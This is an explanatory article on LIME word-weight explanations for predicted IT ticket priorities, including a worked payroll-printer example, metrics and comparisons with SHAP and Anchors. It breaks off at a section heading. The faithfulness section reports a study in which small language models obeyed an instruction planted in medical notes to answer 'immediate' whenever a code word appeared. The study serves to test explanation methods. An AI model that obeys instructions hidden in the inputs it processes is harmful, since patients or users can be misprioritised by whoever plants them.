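# Explaining predicted ticket priorities in IT support: how LIME works and whether its explanations help operators

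## How IT tickets get a priority and how a classifier predicts it

IT support desks deal with broken equipment, lost access and faulty software. They record each problem or request as a ticket, and a large desk receives thousands of tickets a month. It cannot work on all of them at once, so each ticket gets a priority, which determines how soon somebody handles it. Traditionally, a person reads the ticket and sets its priority. Researchers and software vendors have since built text classifiers, programs that learn from old tickets to predict the label of a new one. Some also show which words counted for or against the predicted label. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) is one of the best-known methods for producing such word lists, which are meant for the operator, the person who accepts, changes or acts on the predicted label.

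### One ticket, from inbox to queue

*AI-Based Classification of IT Support Requests in Enterprise Service Management Systems* (2026), a study by researchers at Klaipeda University in Lithuania, describes how a real company's IT desk handles requests. Suppose an employee emails the desk with the subject line "URGENT: payroll printer offline". An operator reads the description and picks a priority from P1 to P4, then chooses a request type (incident, change request, access and so on) and a responsible team. If the description lacks detail, the operator may contact the sender. The ticket then enters the team's queue.

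The priority usually rests on two other judgements. Impact is how many people or services the problem affects. Urgency is how soon someone must solve it to avoid harm to the work. A fixed matrix turns the pair into a rank, as in this version from Lê and Ait Bachir (2025), in *Learning to Prioritize IT Tickets*:

| Urgency | Impact: system-wide | Impact: multiple users | Impact: single user |
|---|---|---|---|
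| High (work blocked) | 1, critical | 2, high | 3, moderate |
| Medium (work impaired) | 2, high | 3, moderate | 4, low |
| Low (inconvenient) | 3, moderate | 4, low | 4, low |

The payroll ticket could get almost any priority in this table. It is a 4 if one clerk is affected and can use another printer down the corridor. It is a 2 if the whole payroll office prints payslips on that machine and payday is tomorrow, and a 1 if the printer is the first device to drop off a failing print server. The subject line doesn't show which case applies, and the word "URGENT" is only the sender's opinion. In *An Empirical Analysis of State-of-Art Classification Models*, Ahmed, Singh and colleagues (2023) say that a basic difficulty of the task is that reports with similar content can belong to a major outage or to a minor fault. One of their examples of a major incident is a printing complaint, recognizable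 as major because all staff are unable to print.

### The labels are old decisions

A classifier learns from tickets that already have a priority label, usually assigned by an operator. It therefore learns to predict how operators at that desk have set priorities in the past, which may not exactly match how much harm a problem will do. If they always raised the priority of payroll tickets by one level, a well-trained model will do so too.

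Studies of software bug reports, which are labelled in a similar way, suggest how unreliable such labels can be. Kanatov, Bayan and Boranbayev (2026), in *Bug Severity Classification with Fine-Tuned Open LLMs*, examined 361,006 reports about the programming tool Eclipse and found that 67.3% had the severity "normal", the form's default. They also cite work by Tian and colleagues, who found inconsistent severities for about half of the duplicate reports in three projects, even though duplicates describe the same problem. These percentages can't be assumed to hold for IT tickets, but when a service desk's form has a default priority, people may leave it unchanged there too.

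Some datasets get their labels in other ways. In the data of Ahmed and colleagues, a report counted as a major incident if the desk had later escalated it or the IT team had linked it to one. Such a label is closer to what really happened, though the first message may contain no hint of it. Kanimozhi Selvi, Jyothi Shri and colleagues, in *Customer Support Ticket Categorization and Prioritization Using Natural Language Processing*, labelled complaints to a financial institution as urgent by matching them against a list of urgent words, with a check for phrases such as "not urgent". A decision tree then predicted these labels with 99.96% accuracy. A tree that had simply relearned the word list would score about this high, so the result is not evidence that the complaints were urgent.

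### Critical tickets are rare, so accuracy misleads

Ahmed and colleagues counted 15,257 major incidents among 493,503 reports from a multinational's agencies (3.1%), 3,779 among 245,696 from its employees (1.5%) and 173 among 217,540 from its customers, fewer than one in a thousand. (The three groups add up to well over the 500,000 records that the paper gives as its total.)

Accuracy, the share of tickets with the right predicted label, is a poor measure on data like these. Of the tickets that Lê and Ait Bachir collected, 94.7% fall into one of four impact classes. A rule that ignores the text and puts every ticket in that class is 94.7% accurate but never finds a ticket from the other three. In the complaints study, Kanimozhi Selvi and colleagues report the same problem with one of their actual models, Naive Bayes, which reached 89.39% accuracy on urgency but found 0% of the urgent complaints.

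Researchers therefore prefer the F1 score, which they build from two simpler quantities. Precision, for a given class, is the share of tickets predicted to be in the class that really are. Recall is the share of tickets really in the class that the model finds. F1 is their harmonic mean,

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

and it is low whenever either of the two is low. Averaging F1 over the classes with equal weight gives macro-F1, in which a class with 40 tickets counts as much as one with 5,000. The rule that puts everything in the biggest impact class gets an F1 of about 97% on that class and zero on the other three, so its macro-F1 is about 24%. This is no invented scenario. Several of the simpler pipelines that Lê and Ait Bachir tried, which grouped similar tickets and gave each group its most common label, scored 94.41% accuracy and 24.28% F1 on impact. Those are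 exactly the figures that the rule would produce.

Ahmed and colleagues also reported AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen major incident above a randomly chosen ordinary one. Their best models reached 95% on employee reports, 93% on agency reports and 74% on customer reports, with an average lead of about 150 minutes. These results were promising for 2023, but when major incidents make up only 1.5% of reports, even a model with a high AUC can produce far more false alarms than correct alerts.

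### Three kinds of classifier

The cheapest approach counts words. The usual scheme, TF-IDF, multiplies how often a word occurs in the ticket by a factor that grows with the word's rarity in the whole collection, so "payroll" counts for more than "please". A linear model then holds one weight per word for each class and computes a score

s = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ,

where each x is a word's TF-IDF value, each w its weight, and b a constant. The class with the highest score wins. For the payroll ticket, the score for high urgency is the constant plus four products, one per word, and anyone can read off which of them was largest. Word order plays no part unless the designer also counts word pairs. Crude as this is, it works well. Gupta (2026), in *Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification*, tested it on 47,837 IT tickets in eight categories (a routing task, not priority)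 and got 84.7% accuracy from one linear model and 86.3% from another. Mohanna and Ait-Bachir (2025), in *A centroid based framework for text classification in ITSM environments*, point to several earlier comparisons with the same outcome, among them one by Wahba and colleagues on 1.6 million support tickets, in which a linear model on TF-IDF matched or beat models built on word embeddings, which represent each word by a list of numbers learned from large amounts of text.

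A transformer is a neural network that computes a representation of each word from the words around it, so it can represent "offline" differently in "printer offline" and "I work offline on Fridays". Developers take a transformer already trained on a large body of general text, add an output layer with one score per class, and continue training it on labelled tickets, a step called fine-tuning. On Gupta's tickets, this raised accuracy only slightly, to 87.7% for a small transformer named DistilBERT. The gain is mainly in rare classes. For request types at the Lithuanian company, *AI-Based Classification of IT Support Requests in Enterprise Service Management Systems* reports accuracy of 82 to 84% for every model, but a macro-F1 of 0.39 for the linear model and 0.49 to 0.51 for two transformers. Unlike the linear model, a fine-tuned transformer has no list of word weights that a person can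 read, and LIME is meant to make up for that.

Large language models (LLMs) can label tickets without being trained on them. The desk writes a prompt that contains the ticket and the permitted labels, and asks for one label back. Gupta tested four small models this way in May 2026. The best, Claude Haiku 4.5 with 24 examples in the prompt, chose the right category for 47.7% of 1,000 tickets, compared with 87.9% for DistilBERT on the same tickets. Gupta acknowledges that the comparison favoured DistilBERT, which had learned the categories from 33,486 labelled tickets, while the prompts gave names such as "Miscellaneous" without a definition. Results from four small models also don't show how well the strongest LLMs would do. LLMs seem to do better at predicting priority, though the evidence comes from customer support tickets rather than IT tickets. Ao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Designing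 Service Systems from Textual Evidence*, measured about 85% accuracy for gpt-5-nano and 76 to 78% for DeepSeek-V3.2, with 200 expert-assessed samples per configuration.

Fine-tuning also works on LLMs. On the Eclipse bug reports, two open models reached macro-F1 scores of 0.305 and 0.321 when prompted, below every word-count model that Kanatov and colleagues tried (0.430 to 0.489). Fine-tuned versions reached 0.526 and 0.485, although the prompted and fine-tuned set-ups differed in more than the training. The better one did not detectably outperform CodeBERT (0.518), a transformer about sixty times smaller.

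### How well a model predicts impact and urgency

The most direct evidence on IT priority comes from Lê and Ait Bachir, who work at EasyVista, a vendor of service-desk software. They used about 26,000 real tickets from one year and fine-tuned a multilingual transformer with 278 million parameters to predict impact and urgency separately. Its input was the ticket's text, including category, department and the equipment concerned, plus the time from submission to the resolution deadline. Each prediction comes with a confidence score. The model's F1 was 86.8% for impact and 70.2% for urgency, compared with 42.6% and 52.2% for the best pipeline without fine-tuning. Both scores are also above the 38 to 55% they quote from earlier work on IT ticket classification.

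The averages hide a good deal. The paper also prints the full table of true against predicted urgency for 5,717 test tickets, from which one can work out how each class fared:

| Urgency class | Tickets in class | Correctly recognised | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 236 | 147 | 62% | 80% | 70% |
| 2 | 1,238 | 804 | 65% | 57% | 61% |
| 3 | 1,765 | 1,180 | 67% | 68% | 68% |
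| 4 | 278 | 27 | 10% | 40% | 16% |
| 5 | 2,200 | 2,116 | 96% | 91% | 94% |

The model correctly classified 147 of the 236 tickets in class 1. Of the other 89, it put 69 in the adjacent class 2 and only 5 in class 5. It failed almost completely on class 4.

The F1 scores in the last column average 61.5% and the same table gives an accuracy of 74.8%, but the paper reports 70.2% and 76.5%, so it would be unwise to rely on the higher figures. For impact the gap is small, 85.5% against 86.8%. The paper also does not specify which end of the urgency scale is most urgent, and its five urgency classes do not match the three rows of its priority matrix. If class 1 is the most urgent, as the numbering of priorities would suggest, the model ranked more than a third of the most urgent tickets too low.

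Lê and Ait Bachir attribute the weaker result for urgency to its subjectivity. Impact follows technical facts that show up in the text, while urgency depends on the user and the situation. That seems right for the payroll printer. The ticket might well name the device and the department, but the sender may not think to mention that payday is tomorrow.

### What each mistake costs

An operator who sees "high urgency" beside the payroll ticket can accept the label, change it, or call the payroll office to check. If the label is too low and the operator accepts it, the ticket waits while people go unpaid. If the label on a printer ticket is too high, a technician goes to fix a printer that could have waited, and someone else's ticket is delayed. Each error of this second kind does less harm, but when half the tickets in a queue are "critical", operators can no longer tell from the labels which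 to handle first. Accepting a wrong prediction is called over-reliance, and rejecting a correct one is called under-reliance.

Gupta shows how to turn such costs into a rule for when to route a ticket automatically. Suppose a correct automatic decision costs nothing, a decision by a person costs 1, and a wrong automatic decision costs 5. If the model is right with probability p, an automatic decision costs 5 × (1 − p) on average, so p must be at least 0.80 to justify it. If a wrong decision costs 20 instead, p must be at least 0.95. With the costs at 0, 1 and 5, and a cut-off tuned on separate data, a linear model still routed 70.5% of tickets automatically, while wrong routes fell from 15.3% to 3.5% of all tickets and the average cost fell by 38%. Gupta stresses that the costs are illustrative, and the calculation assumes that people never misroute a ticket. The rule also requires probabilities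 that reflect how often the model is right, which one of the prompted LLMs did not provide: it gave every ticket a confidence of 1.000 but was right on 45.9% of them.

Predicting priority 4 for a priority 1 ticket is a much worse mistake than predicting priority 2. Two models with similar average scores can differ a lot on the mistakes that matter. Kanatov and colleagues found that one fine-tuned LLM identified 36% of the Critical bug reports and another identified 69%, but the second identified only 21% of the Minor ones. The second model had the lower macro-F1, but a support desk most concerned about missing outages would still choose it.

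### Automated triage by late 2026

Automatic ticket classification was an ordinary product feature by 2026. IT Brew's *How automation is impacting the help desk*, from March of that year, lists it with password resets and application access among the basic tasks that service-desk tools now automate. ITPro's *Helping the helpdesk* describes AI agents that handle first-line requests through to a solution. Neither article gives the share of IT desks that let software set the priority. Both instead cite figures on customer service from the research firm Gartner. IT Brew cites a November 2025 survey of more than 300 customer service leaders, in which 55% reported stable staffing while handling more customers with AI, and about one in five had cut staff. ITPro cites a forecast for 2029 that 80% of common customer service issues will be resolved without a person.

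*TickIt* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes an LLM system used at Volcano Engine, ByteDance's cloud platform. After each new exchange between a customer and a support analyst, the system reclassifies the ticket as a system failure, a complaint, another predefined kind of trouble, or "Others". It escalates anything except "Others" to on-call engineers or customer managers, unless a similar ticket has already been escalated. This is close to automatic prioritization, though the tickets come from a cloud provider's customers, and people still talk to the customer and fix the fault.

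The Lithuanian company's researchers set out to automate the request type and the responsible team, the steps they considered slowest and most prone to error, but left the choice between P1 and P4 to the operator. Even for the request type, *AI-Based Classification of IT Support Requests in Enterprise Service Management Systems* treats the prediction as a suggestion that the operator can confirm or override. If the operator does neither, the suggestion becomes the final label. A busy operator can therefore accept a prediction without looking at it, and if the desk later retrains the classifier on its own records, that prediction becomes a training label.

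## How LIME explains one prediction

LIME produces word weights for classifiers that have none of their own, such as a fine-tuned transformer. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed it to work without access to the inside of the classifier, using only the probabilities the classifier returns for the texts it receives. LIME deletes words from the ticket in many combinations, records how the probability of a label changes, and fits a simple linear model to the results. This linear model, called the local surrogate, approximates the classifier on variations of that one ticket, and its coefficients are the word weights that the operator sees.

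Sokol and Flach (2020), in *Explainability Fact Sheets*, call a method like LIME post-hoc, because one model makes the prediction and another explains it. A linear TF-IDF classifier uses its word weights to make the prediction, whereas LIME's word weights are estimates that depend on several settings most users never change.

### Making variants of the ticket

LIME first turns the ticket into a word-presence vector with one entry per distinct word. For the ticket "urgent payroll printer offline" the vector is (1, 1, 1, 1), and (1, 1, 1, 0) is the same ticket without "offline". Ribeiro and colleagues keep this vector separate from the features the classifier uses. A transformer may turn each piece of a word into hundreds of numbers, but LIME records only which words are present.

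According to its documentation, the LIME library by default splits text into words at every run of characters other than letters, digits and underscores. The server name "srv-print-02" becomes three words, and the network address 10.0.0.12 becomes "10", "0" and "12". Deleting a word removes all its occurrences, so both zeros in the address disappear together. An alternative setting treats each position separately and replaces deleted words with a placeholder. According to the documentation, this setting is only for classifiers that use word order. These include transformers, so a support desk that uses one should probably switch the setting on.

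Some parts of a ticket stay the same in every variant. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". No list of image regions can explain that label, because the tone is everywhere. Exclamation marks are a likely equivalent in tickets. LIME's default settings never delete them, so if a classifier had learned to rank tickets with three exclamation marks higher, the word list would not show this. The list also can't contain words that the sender left out, so if a ticket doesn't mention that payday is tomorrow, the explanation won't either.

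LIME next creates variants of the ticket by deleting words. For each variant of a ticket with d distinct words, it picks a number from 1 to d, each equally likely, and deletes that many words at random. By default, it collects about 5,000 samples, starting with the unchanged ticket. A four-word ticket has only 16 possible variants, including the full ticket and the empty text, so nearly all the samples are repeats. About a quarter are empty. A ticket with 40 distinct words has about a trillion possible variants, and LIME samples a tiny fraction of them. On average, these samples are missing about half the words.

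LIME then sends every variant to the classifier and records the probability of the label. Many variants are not normal sentences. *LIME-LLM* (2026) argues that a classifier trained on natural text gives unreliable outputs on fragments like "movie bad", which is what deletion leaves of "The movie was bad". It uses a large language model to write fluent variants instead. The problem probably matters less for a subject line like "payroll printer offline", which is already a fragment, than for a long description in full sentences.

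### The formula

With the variants and their probabilities in hand, LIME looks for the surrogate that fits them best while staying short enough to read. Ribeiro and colleagues write this as

ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of [ L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g) ].

Here x is the ticket, ξ(x) its explanation, and f the classifier's probability for the label in question. G is the family of permitted surrogates, and g is one member of it. L measures how badly g imitates f, πₓ sets how much each variant counts, and Ω penalises complexity. For text, the surrogate is linear,

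g(z′) = w₀ + w₁z′₁ + … + w_d z′_d,

where z′ is the word-presence vector of a variant, each w from w₁ onwards is a word weight, and w₀ is a constant. The error is a weighted sum of squares over all variants z,

L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))².

The penalty Ω is zero if at most K words have nonzero weights and infinite otherwise, so the word list contains at most K words.

Trying every possible set of K words would take too long, so the 2016 paper picks them with the lasso, a regression that pushes most weights to exactly zero, and then fits the chosen words again by least squares. The library lists up to ten words by default. For lists longer than six words, it fits all the words once, keeps those with the largest weights, and refits. For lists of six or fewer, it adds words one at a time. In both cases the final fit is a ridge regression, which pulls all the weights slightly towards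 zero. Mardaoui and Garreau (2020), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, argue that this pull is negligible with 5,000 variants and a few dozen words.

The proximity weight, also called the kernel, is

πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²).

D is the cosine distance between the two word-presence vectors, which equals 1 − √(1 − t) when a share t of the distinct words is missing. The width σ controls how fast the weight falls as words disappear. The library's default width is 25, but the code multiplies distances by 100, so this corresponds to 0.25 in the units used here, with σ² = 2 × 0.25². A variant that has lost a quarter of its words gets a weight of 0.87, one that has lost half gets 0.50, and one that has lost three quarters gets 0.14, compared with 1 for the full ticket. This weighting treats "local" broadly, and Mardaoui and Garreau point out that the weight depends only on how many distinct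 words are missing, not on which ones.

They know of no principled way to choose the width, and consider the default unsatisfactory in many respects. In one of their experiments, the word "came" had a negative weight at a width of about 0.1 and a positive one above 0.2. ELI5, another library with a version of LIME for text, uses the cosine similarity itself as the proximity weight by default. Two products advertised as offering LIME explanations can therefore show different word weights for the same prediction.

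### The payroll ticket, worked through

A made-up classifier, simple enough to check by hand, shows what the weights do and don't tell. Let its probability of high urgency be

P(high) = 0.10 + 0.50 if "urgent" is present + 0.30 if "payroll" and "offline" are both present.

"Printer" does not affect the probability, and "payroll" and "offline" affect it only when both are present. The probability for the full ticket is 0.90. The table shows 8 of the 16 variants, along with the predictions of a linear surrogate fitted to all 16 with equal weight. The last column gives the default proximity weight, which this first fit does not use.

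| Words left in the ticket | Classifier | Surrogate | Proximity weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| urgent payroll printer offline | 0.90 | 0.825 | 1.00 |
| urgent payroll offline | 0.90 | 0.825 | 0.87 |
| urgent payroll printer | 0.60 | 0.675 | 0.87 |
| payroll printer offline | 0.40 | 0.325 | 0.87 |
| urgent printer | 0.60 | 0.525 | 0.50 |
| payroll offline | 0.40 | 0.325 | 0.50 |
| printer | 0.10 | 0.025 | 0.14 |
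| (none) | 0.10 | 0.025 | 0.0003 |

The surrogate is

g = 0.025 + 0.50 × urgent + 0.15 × payroll + 0.15 × offline + 0 × printer.

The weight for "urgent" is exactly right, but the weight for "offline" understates the effect of deleting that word from the full ticket. The deletion lowers the classifier's probability by 0.30, from 0.90 to 0.60, but lowers the surrogate's output by only 0.15. An operator who relied on the word list would wrongly expect a probability of 0.75 without "offline".

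A linear surrogate has one weight per word and must use it in every variant. Adding "offline" raises the probability by 0.30 if "payroll" is present and has no effect otherwise. Each case makes up half of the 16 variants, so the best single weight is the average, 0.15. The same reasoning gives "payroll" a weight of 0.15. The two weights add up to the correct 0.30, but the surrogate cannot represent that the words raise the probability only together. As a result, its prediction is off by 0.075 on every variant, including the ticket itself, for which it predicts 0.825.

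Ribeiro and colleagues suggest measuring the surrogate's fit on the variants and showing it to the user. The library returns an R² score, which is the share of the variation in the classifier's outputs that the surrogate accounts for. In this example it is 0.93. Most people would find that reassuring, but one of the weights is half of what an operator might take it to mean.

Descriptions of LIME often omit this. *When Explanations Cannot Be Read* (2026), for example, says that the words whose removal changes the prediction most receive the largest weights. That holds when words act independently. Suppose "urgent" added only 0.25 in the example instead of 0.50. Its weight would still be well above the 0.15 for "offline", yet deleting "offline" would lower the prediction by 0.30, while deleting "urgent" would lower it by only 0.25.

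Limiting the list to K words can add to the confusion. With K = 2, the surrogate keeps "urgent" and one of the two tied words, say "payroll". The refitted weights are still 0.50 and 0.15, but the surrogate's prediction for the full ticket is now 0.75, and "offline" is missing from the list even though the classifier depends on it just as much as on "payroll". Which of the two words the operator sees depends on chance or word order.

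### What proximity weights change

With LIME's default proximity weights, variants closer to the full ticket count more. Those variants usually still contain "payroll", so deleting "offline" usually lowers the model's output by the full 0.30. This raises the fitted weights of both words. The next table compares three versions of the fit with the actual effect of deleting each word.

| Word | Actual drop when deleted | All variants equal | With proximity weights | With LIME's sampling as well |
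|---|---|---|---|---|
| urgent | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| payroll | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| offline | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| printer | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.02 |
| *Predicted P(high), full ticket* | *0.90 (classifier)* | *0.825* | *0.87* | *0.83* |

The fourth column still uses each of the 16 variants once, while the last column also reflects how LIME samples them. The full ticket appears once in 5,000 samples, so it has almost no influence on the fit despite having the highest proximity weight. The surrogate's prediction for it falls back to 0.83, and "printer", which the classifier ignores, gets a weight of −0.02. This weight is a side effect of fitting a linear model to a pair of words that don't act linearly. On a real word list, an operator couldn't distinguish it from weak evidence against high urgency.

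A much narrower kernel would bring the weights for "payroll" and "offline" close to 0.30 each, but the result would then depend on a handful of variants and the surrogate would be inaccurate for the rest. The four actual drops in probability add up to 1.10, so a surrogate that matched them all and predicted 0.90 for the full ticket would give the empty ticket a probability of −0.20. Changing the kernel width can't fix this, because a surrogate with one weight per word can't represent how two words act together.

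### What the weights mean for simple models

Mardaoui and Garreau did a general version of the hand calculation. They worked out which values LIME's weights approach as the number of variants grows, using the library's default procedure for text except that they kept all the words in the list. When the kernel is very wide, a word's weight is, up to a constant factor and small errors, the average probability over variants that contain it minus the typical average over variants that contain some other word. A word therefore gets a large weight if the classifier's output tends to be higher when the word is there.

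Mardaoui and Garreau also proved that if a classifier is the sum of two simpler ones, its word weights are the sums of theirs. In the payroll example, the part that depends on "urgent" alone therefore gives a weight to "urgent" and zero to every other word, so any odd weights come from the part that depends on the pair of words. For rules that require several words at once, they found that each required word gets a large positive weight and all the others get small ones. When the kernel is wide, these small weights shrink as the text gets longer.

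They checked this on a decision tree that outputs 1 if a restaurant review contains "food" or both "about" and "everything". Over 100 runs of LIME on a review with 35 distinct words, the weights matched the theory. All three words stood out, and "food", which is enough by itself to make the output 1, got the largest weight. A reader would correctly learn from the list which words matter, but not that "about" only counts when "everything" is also present.

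For a linear model on TF-IDF values, LIME's weight for a word is approximately

1.36 × (the model's coefficient for the word) × (the word's TF-IDF value).

Apart from the factor 1.36, this is the product anyone could have read directly from the model. The factor arises because the software rescales the TF-IDF values of each text to a fixed overall length, so deleting some words raises the values of the rest. It is roughly the same for every word and doesn't affect their ranking. Mardaoui and Garreau derived the formula for a very wide kernel, but in their experiment on a text with 29 distinct words it also matched LIME's output at the default width. The formula describes a model whose output is the linear score itself, but a ticket classifier usually converts its scores into probabilities, and that conversion isn't linear.

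So LIME passes a basic test by giving sensible answers on models that people can already read. The results don't extend to transformers, and Mardaoui and Garreau leave more complex models to future work. They also concede that their theorem requires an unreasonably large number of variants for long texts, so 5,000 variants don't guarantee that a second run will give the same weights.

Even a perfect set of weights would describe only the classifier's behavior. In the example, deleting "urgent" lowers the probability from 0.90 to 0.40 but does not change the printer's condition. Sokol and Flach warn that most explanations are not causal and that users need to know this.

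### Several priority levels

The example has one label, "high", but a real desk may have four priorities. LIME explains each class separately, with f as the probability of that class, so priorities P1 to P4 give four word lists. Which list the operator should see depends on the decision. If "payroll" has a weight of 0.20 for P1 and 0.15 for P2, it favors P1 over P2 by only 0.05, even though it looks like strong evidence for P1 on the first list. It mostly lowers the probabilities of P3 and P4. Because each explanation is a weighted sum, subtracting the second list from the first explains "P1 rather than P2", provided both lists come from the same variants and keep the same words.

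By default, the library explains the class with index 1, which is the second class because it counts from 0. This is usually the class of interest when there are only two. But if the classes are P1 to P4 in order, an installation that keeps the default would explain P2 on every ticket, even where the classifier had predicted P4. The option "top_labels" avoids this by explaining the classes with the highest probabilities.

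LIME also ignores the order of priorities, treating P1 and P2 as no more alike than P1 and P4. A desk that wants a single list of word weights for "how far up the queue" could explain the expected priority instead, 1 × P(P1) + 2 × P(P2) + 3 × P(P3) + 4 × P(P4). A negative weight would then mean that the word moves the ticket up. The drawback is that an expected priority of 2.5 could come from an even split between P2 and P3 or between P1 and P4.

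### Impact and urgency predicted separately

The model of Lê and Ait Bachir predicts impact and urgency separately, so LIME can explain its output in two ways. It can explain each prediction separately, and the operator sees a list for each. It can also explain the final priority by treating the classifier and the priority matrix as one function that takes a text and returns a priority.

Explaining the urgency judgement alone can give very different weights from explaining the combined result. In the matrix that Lê and Ait Bachir print, a fault that affects a single user is priority 4 whether its urgency is medium or low. Suppose the word "slow" moves such a ticket from low to medium urgency. The word then gets a clear positive weight on the urgency list. If the combined function returns only the final priority, the same word gets a weight close to zero as long as the variants stay in the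 single-user column, because the priority does not change. Both lists are correct. The combined list explains the ticket's place in the queue, but an operator who wants to check the urgency judgement needs the urgency list.

Word lists have two more problems with this model. The model receives all the text fields as one string, with a short prefix such as "Ticket title:" before each field. If "printer" occurs in the title and again as the name of the equipment, LIME's default deletion removes both, and the weight doesn't show which field mattered. The model also receives the time to the resolution deadline as a number, which stays the same in all 5,000 variants. If a short deadline were the main reason for a prediction of high urgency, its effect would be included in the constant w₀, and the list would show only the words that had some further effect.

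The confidence score that Lê and Ait Bachir show beside each label is unsuitable for LIME to explain. They divide the gap between the two highest raw outputs by the sum of their absolute values. Raw outputs of 4 and 1 give a confidence of 60%, which doesn't mean a 60% chance of being right. Worse, when a deletion changes the predicted label, the score measures confidence in the new label instead. LIME needs the probability of one fixed label or, if that is unavailable, a 1 or 0 for whether the classifier chose that label. Only the 1 or 0 is available for a prompted LLM that reports the same confidence for every ticket.

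### What an explanation costs

The linear fit takes almost no time. What costs time is querying the classifier. Lê and Ait Bachir report 0.8 seconds per prediction on an ordinary processor, which is fast enough to label tickets as they arrive. At LIME's default of 5,000 variants, a single explanation would take

5,000 × 0.8 s = 4,000 s, or about 67 minutes,

if the processor handled the variants one by one. Aktas and Yilmaz (2020), in *Automated Issue Assignment*, report that Softtech, the software subsidiary of a Turkish bank, receives about 350 issue reports a day. Explaining that many with Lê and Ait Bachir's model would take some 389 hours of processor time daily, enough to keep 16 machines busy around the clock. (Softtech's own system does attach LIME-style explanations to its team assignments, but it uses different classifiers.)

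How long an explanation takes depends heavily on the classifier. Using 5,000 variants on a laptop, Ribeiro and colleagues explained a prediction from a random forest of 1,000 decision trees in under three seconds, but a prediction from a large image network took around ten minutes to explain. Processing variants in batches, especially on a graphics card, speeds up a transformer considerably. To explain a ticket in ten seconds with 5,000 variants, a service desk's classifier would have to make 500 predictions a second. If the classifier is an LLM that charges per request, each explained ticket takes money as well as time, because it requires 5,000 extra requests.

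Using fewer variants saves time but gives noisier weights. Interpreto, another explanation library, uses 100 by default, which would take 80 seconds at 0.8 seconds each. Sampling is unnecessary for very short tickets. The payroll ticket has only 16 variants, so a program that stored each answer instead of repeating the query could cover them all in 13 seconds with no sampling error. This would still be faster than 5,000 queries for texts of up to 12 distinct words, which have at most 4,096 variants. Explaining more labels adds little time, because the classifier returns all its probabilities at once and LIME can reuse them. A desk can also save time by explaining only the tickets operators ask about, although those operators then have to wait.

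### SHAP and Anchors

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP, which also gives every word a number for one prediction. They proved that, within a broad class of methods, only one way of assigning these numbers has a certain set of desirable properties. The numbers are Shapley values, which game theorists use to divide a joint payoff fairly among players. A word's value is the average rise in probability when it is added, over every possible order of adding the words to an empty ticket. In the payroll example, "urgent" always adds 0.50. "Payroll" adds 0.30 in the half of the orders where "offline" is already there and nothing in the rest, so it gets 0.15, and so does "offline". These values match the weights from the fit that counted all variants equally. If the 0.30 had required three words instead of two, they would differ, with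 0.10 per word from SHAP and 0.075 from the equal-weight fit. Added to the empty ticket's 0.10, the SHAP values in the payroll example total exactly the classifier's 0.90. SHAP guarantees that its numbers add up to the prediction in this way, and LIME does not. SHAP still splits the pair's effect between the two words, so an operator who expects 0.75 without "offline" would be wrong here as well. The exact calculation uses all variants, more than a billion for a ticket of 30 distinct words, so in practice software estimates the values from a sample.

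Anchors, a later method by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin that *A Sea of Words* (2022) analyses for text, gives no weights. It looks for a small set of words that, if kept, should almost always lead the classifier to return the same label, however the rest of the text changes. Suppose the made-up classifier labels a ticket "high" when the probability exceeds 0.5. With "urgent" present, the probability is at least 0.60, so the label is always "high" and "urgent" alone is an anchor. Without it, the probability never exceeds 0.40. "Payroll" and "offline" therefore don't affect the label, and the anchor leaves them out, while LIME lists both because they affect the probability. The anchor shows an operator more directly that this classifier would label any version of the ticket "high" as long as it contained "urgent". But it doesn't show that the probability was 0.90 rather than 0.60, and when a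 prediction depends on many weak clues, even the shortest anchor may include most of the ticket.

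## Whether the listed words are the ones the model used

Anyone can check LIME's word list for the payroll ticket against the made-up classifier, because it is a one-line formula. A fine-tuned transformer has hundreds of millions of parameters and no such formula, so an operator who sees "urgent" and "payroll" highlighted can't look up whether the prediction depended on those words. Researchers have only indirect ways of finding out.

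### Faithfulness, plausibility, fit and stability

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model used, and plausibility is how reasonable the explanation looks to a person. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) criticize researchers for often confusing the two, and consider this dangerous. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. If the explanation is convincing but wrong about the model, the judge may rely on the prediction for reasons the model didn't use.

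Suppose a tool highlighted "payroll" and "printer" on the payroll ticket. This list would be unfaithful, because the made-up classifier doesn't use "printer" and more than half of its 0.90 comes from "urgent". Most operators would still find the list sensible, probably more so than one headed by "urgent", which is only the sender's opinion.

A faithful list can also look absurd. Delaunay (2026), in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, tested small language models that return a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text. One task was to sort synthetic medical notes by how soon the patient needs care. For some routine notes, Delaunay added an instruction to answer "immediate" if the note contained a certain code word, such as "velvet". In the 22 single-word tests where the model applied this rule, deleting the code word lowered the probability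 of "immediate" from about 0.98 to below 0.01, and LIME ranked the code word first every time. A doctor who saw "velvet" at the top of the list would think the tool was broken, even though it had correctly identified the word the model used.

Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement should not be used to test faithfulness. People who could tell whether an explanation matched the model wouldn't need the explanation. Better decisions don't prove faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a tool that highlights random content words when the prediction is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Its users would make better decisions by accepting the predictions with nicer-looking highlights, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its answer.

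Goodness of fit, which many papers call fidelity, measures only how closely the surrogate's outputs match the classifier's. A low R² is a good reason to distrust a word list, but individual weights can be wrong even when R² is high, as the payroll example showed.

*Statistical stability indices for LIME* (Visani, Bagli and colleagues, 2020) uses "stability" to mean that repeated runs under the same conditions give the same explanation. A tool that listed the words of every ticket in alphabetical order would be perfectly stable but would reveal nothing about the model. Instability does count against an explanation, because if two runs on the same ticket and model give clearly different lists, at least one of them contains an error. *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025), a survey of LIME variants, also treats poor fit and instability as separate problems.

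### Deleting the listed words

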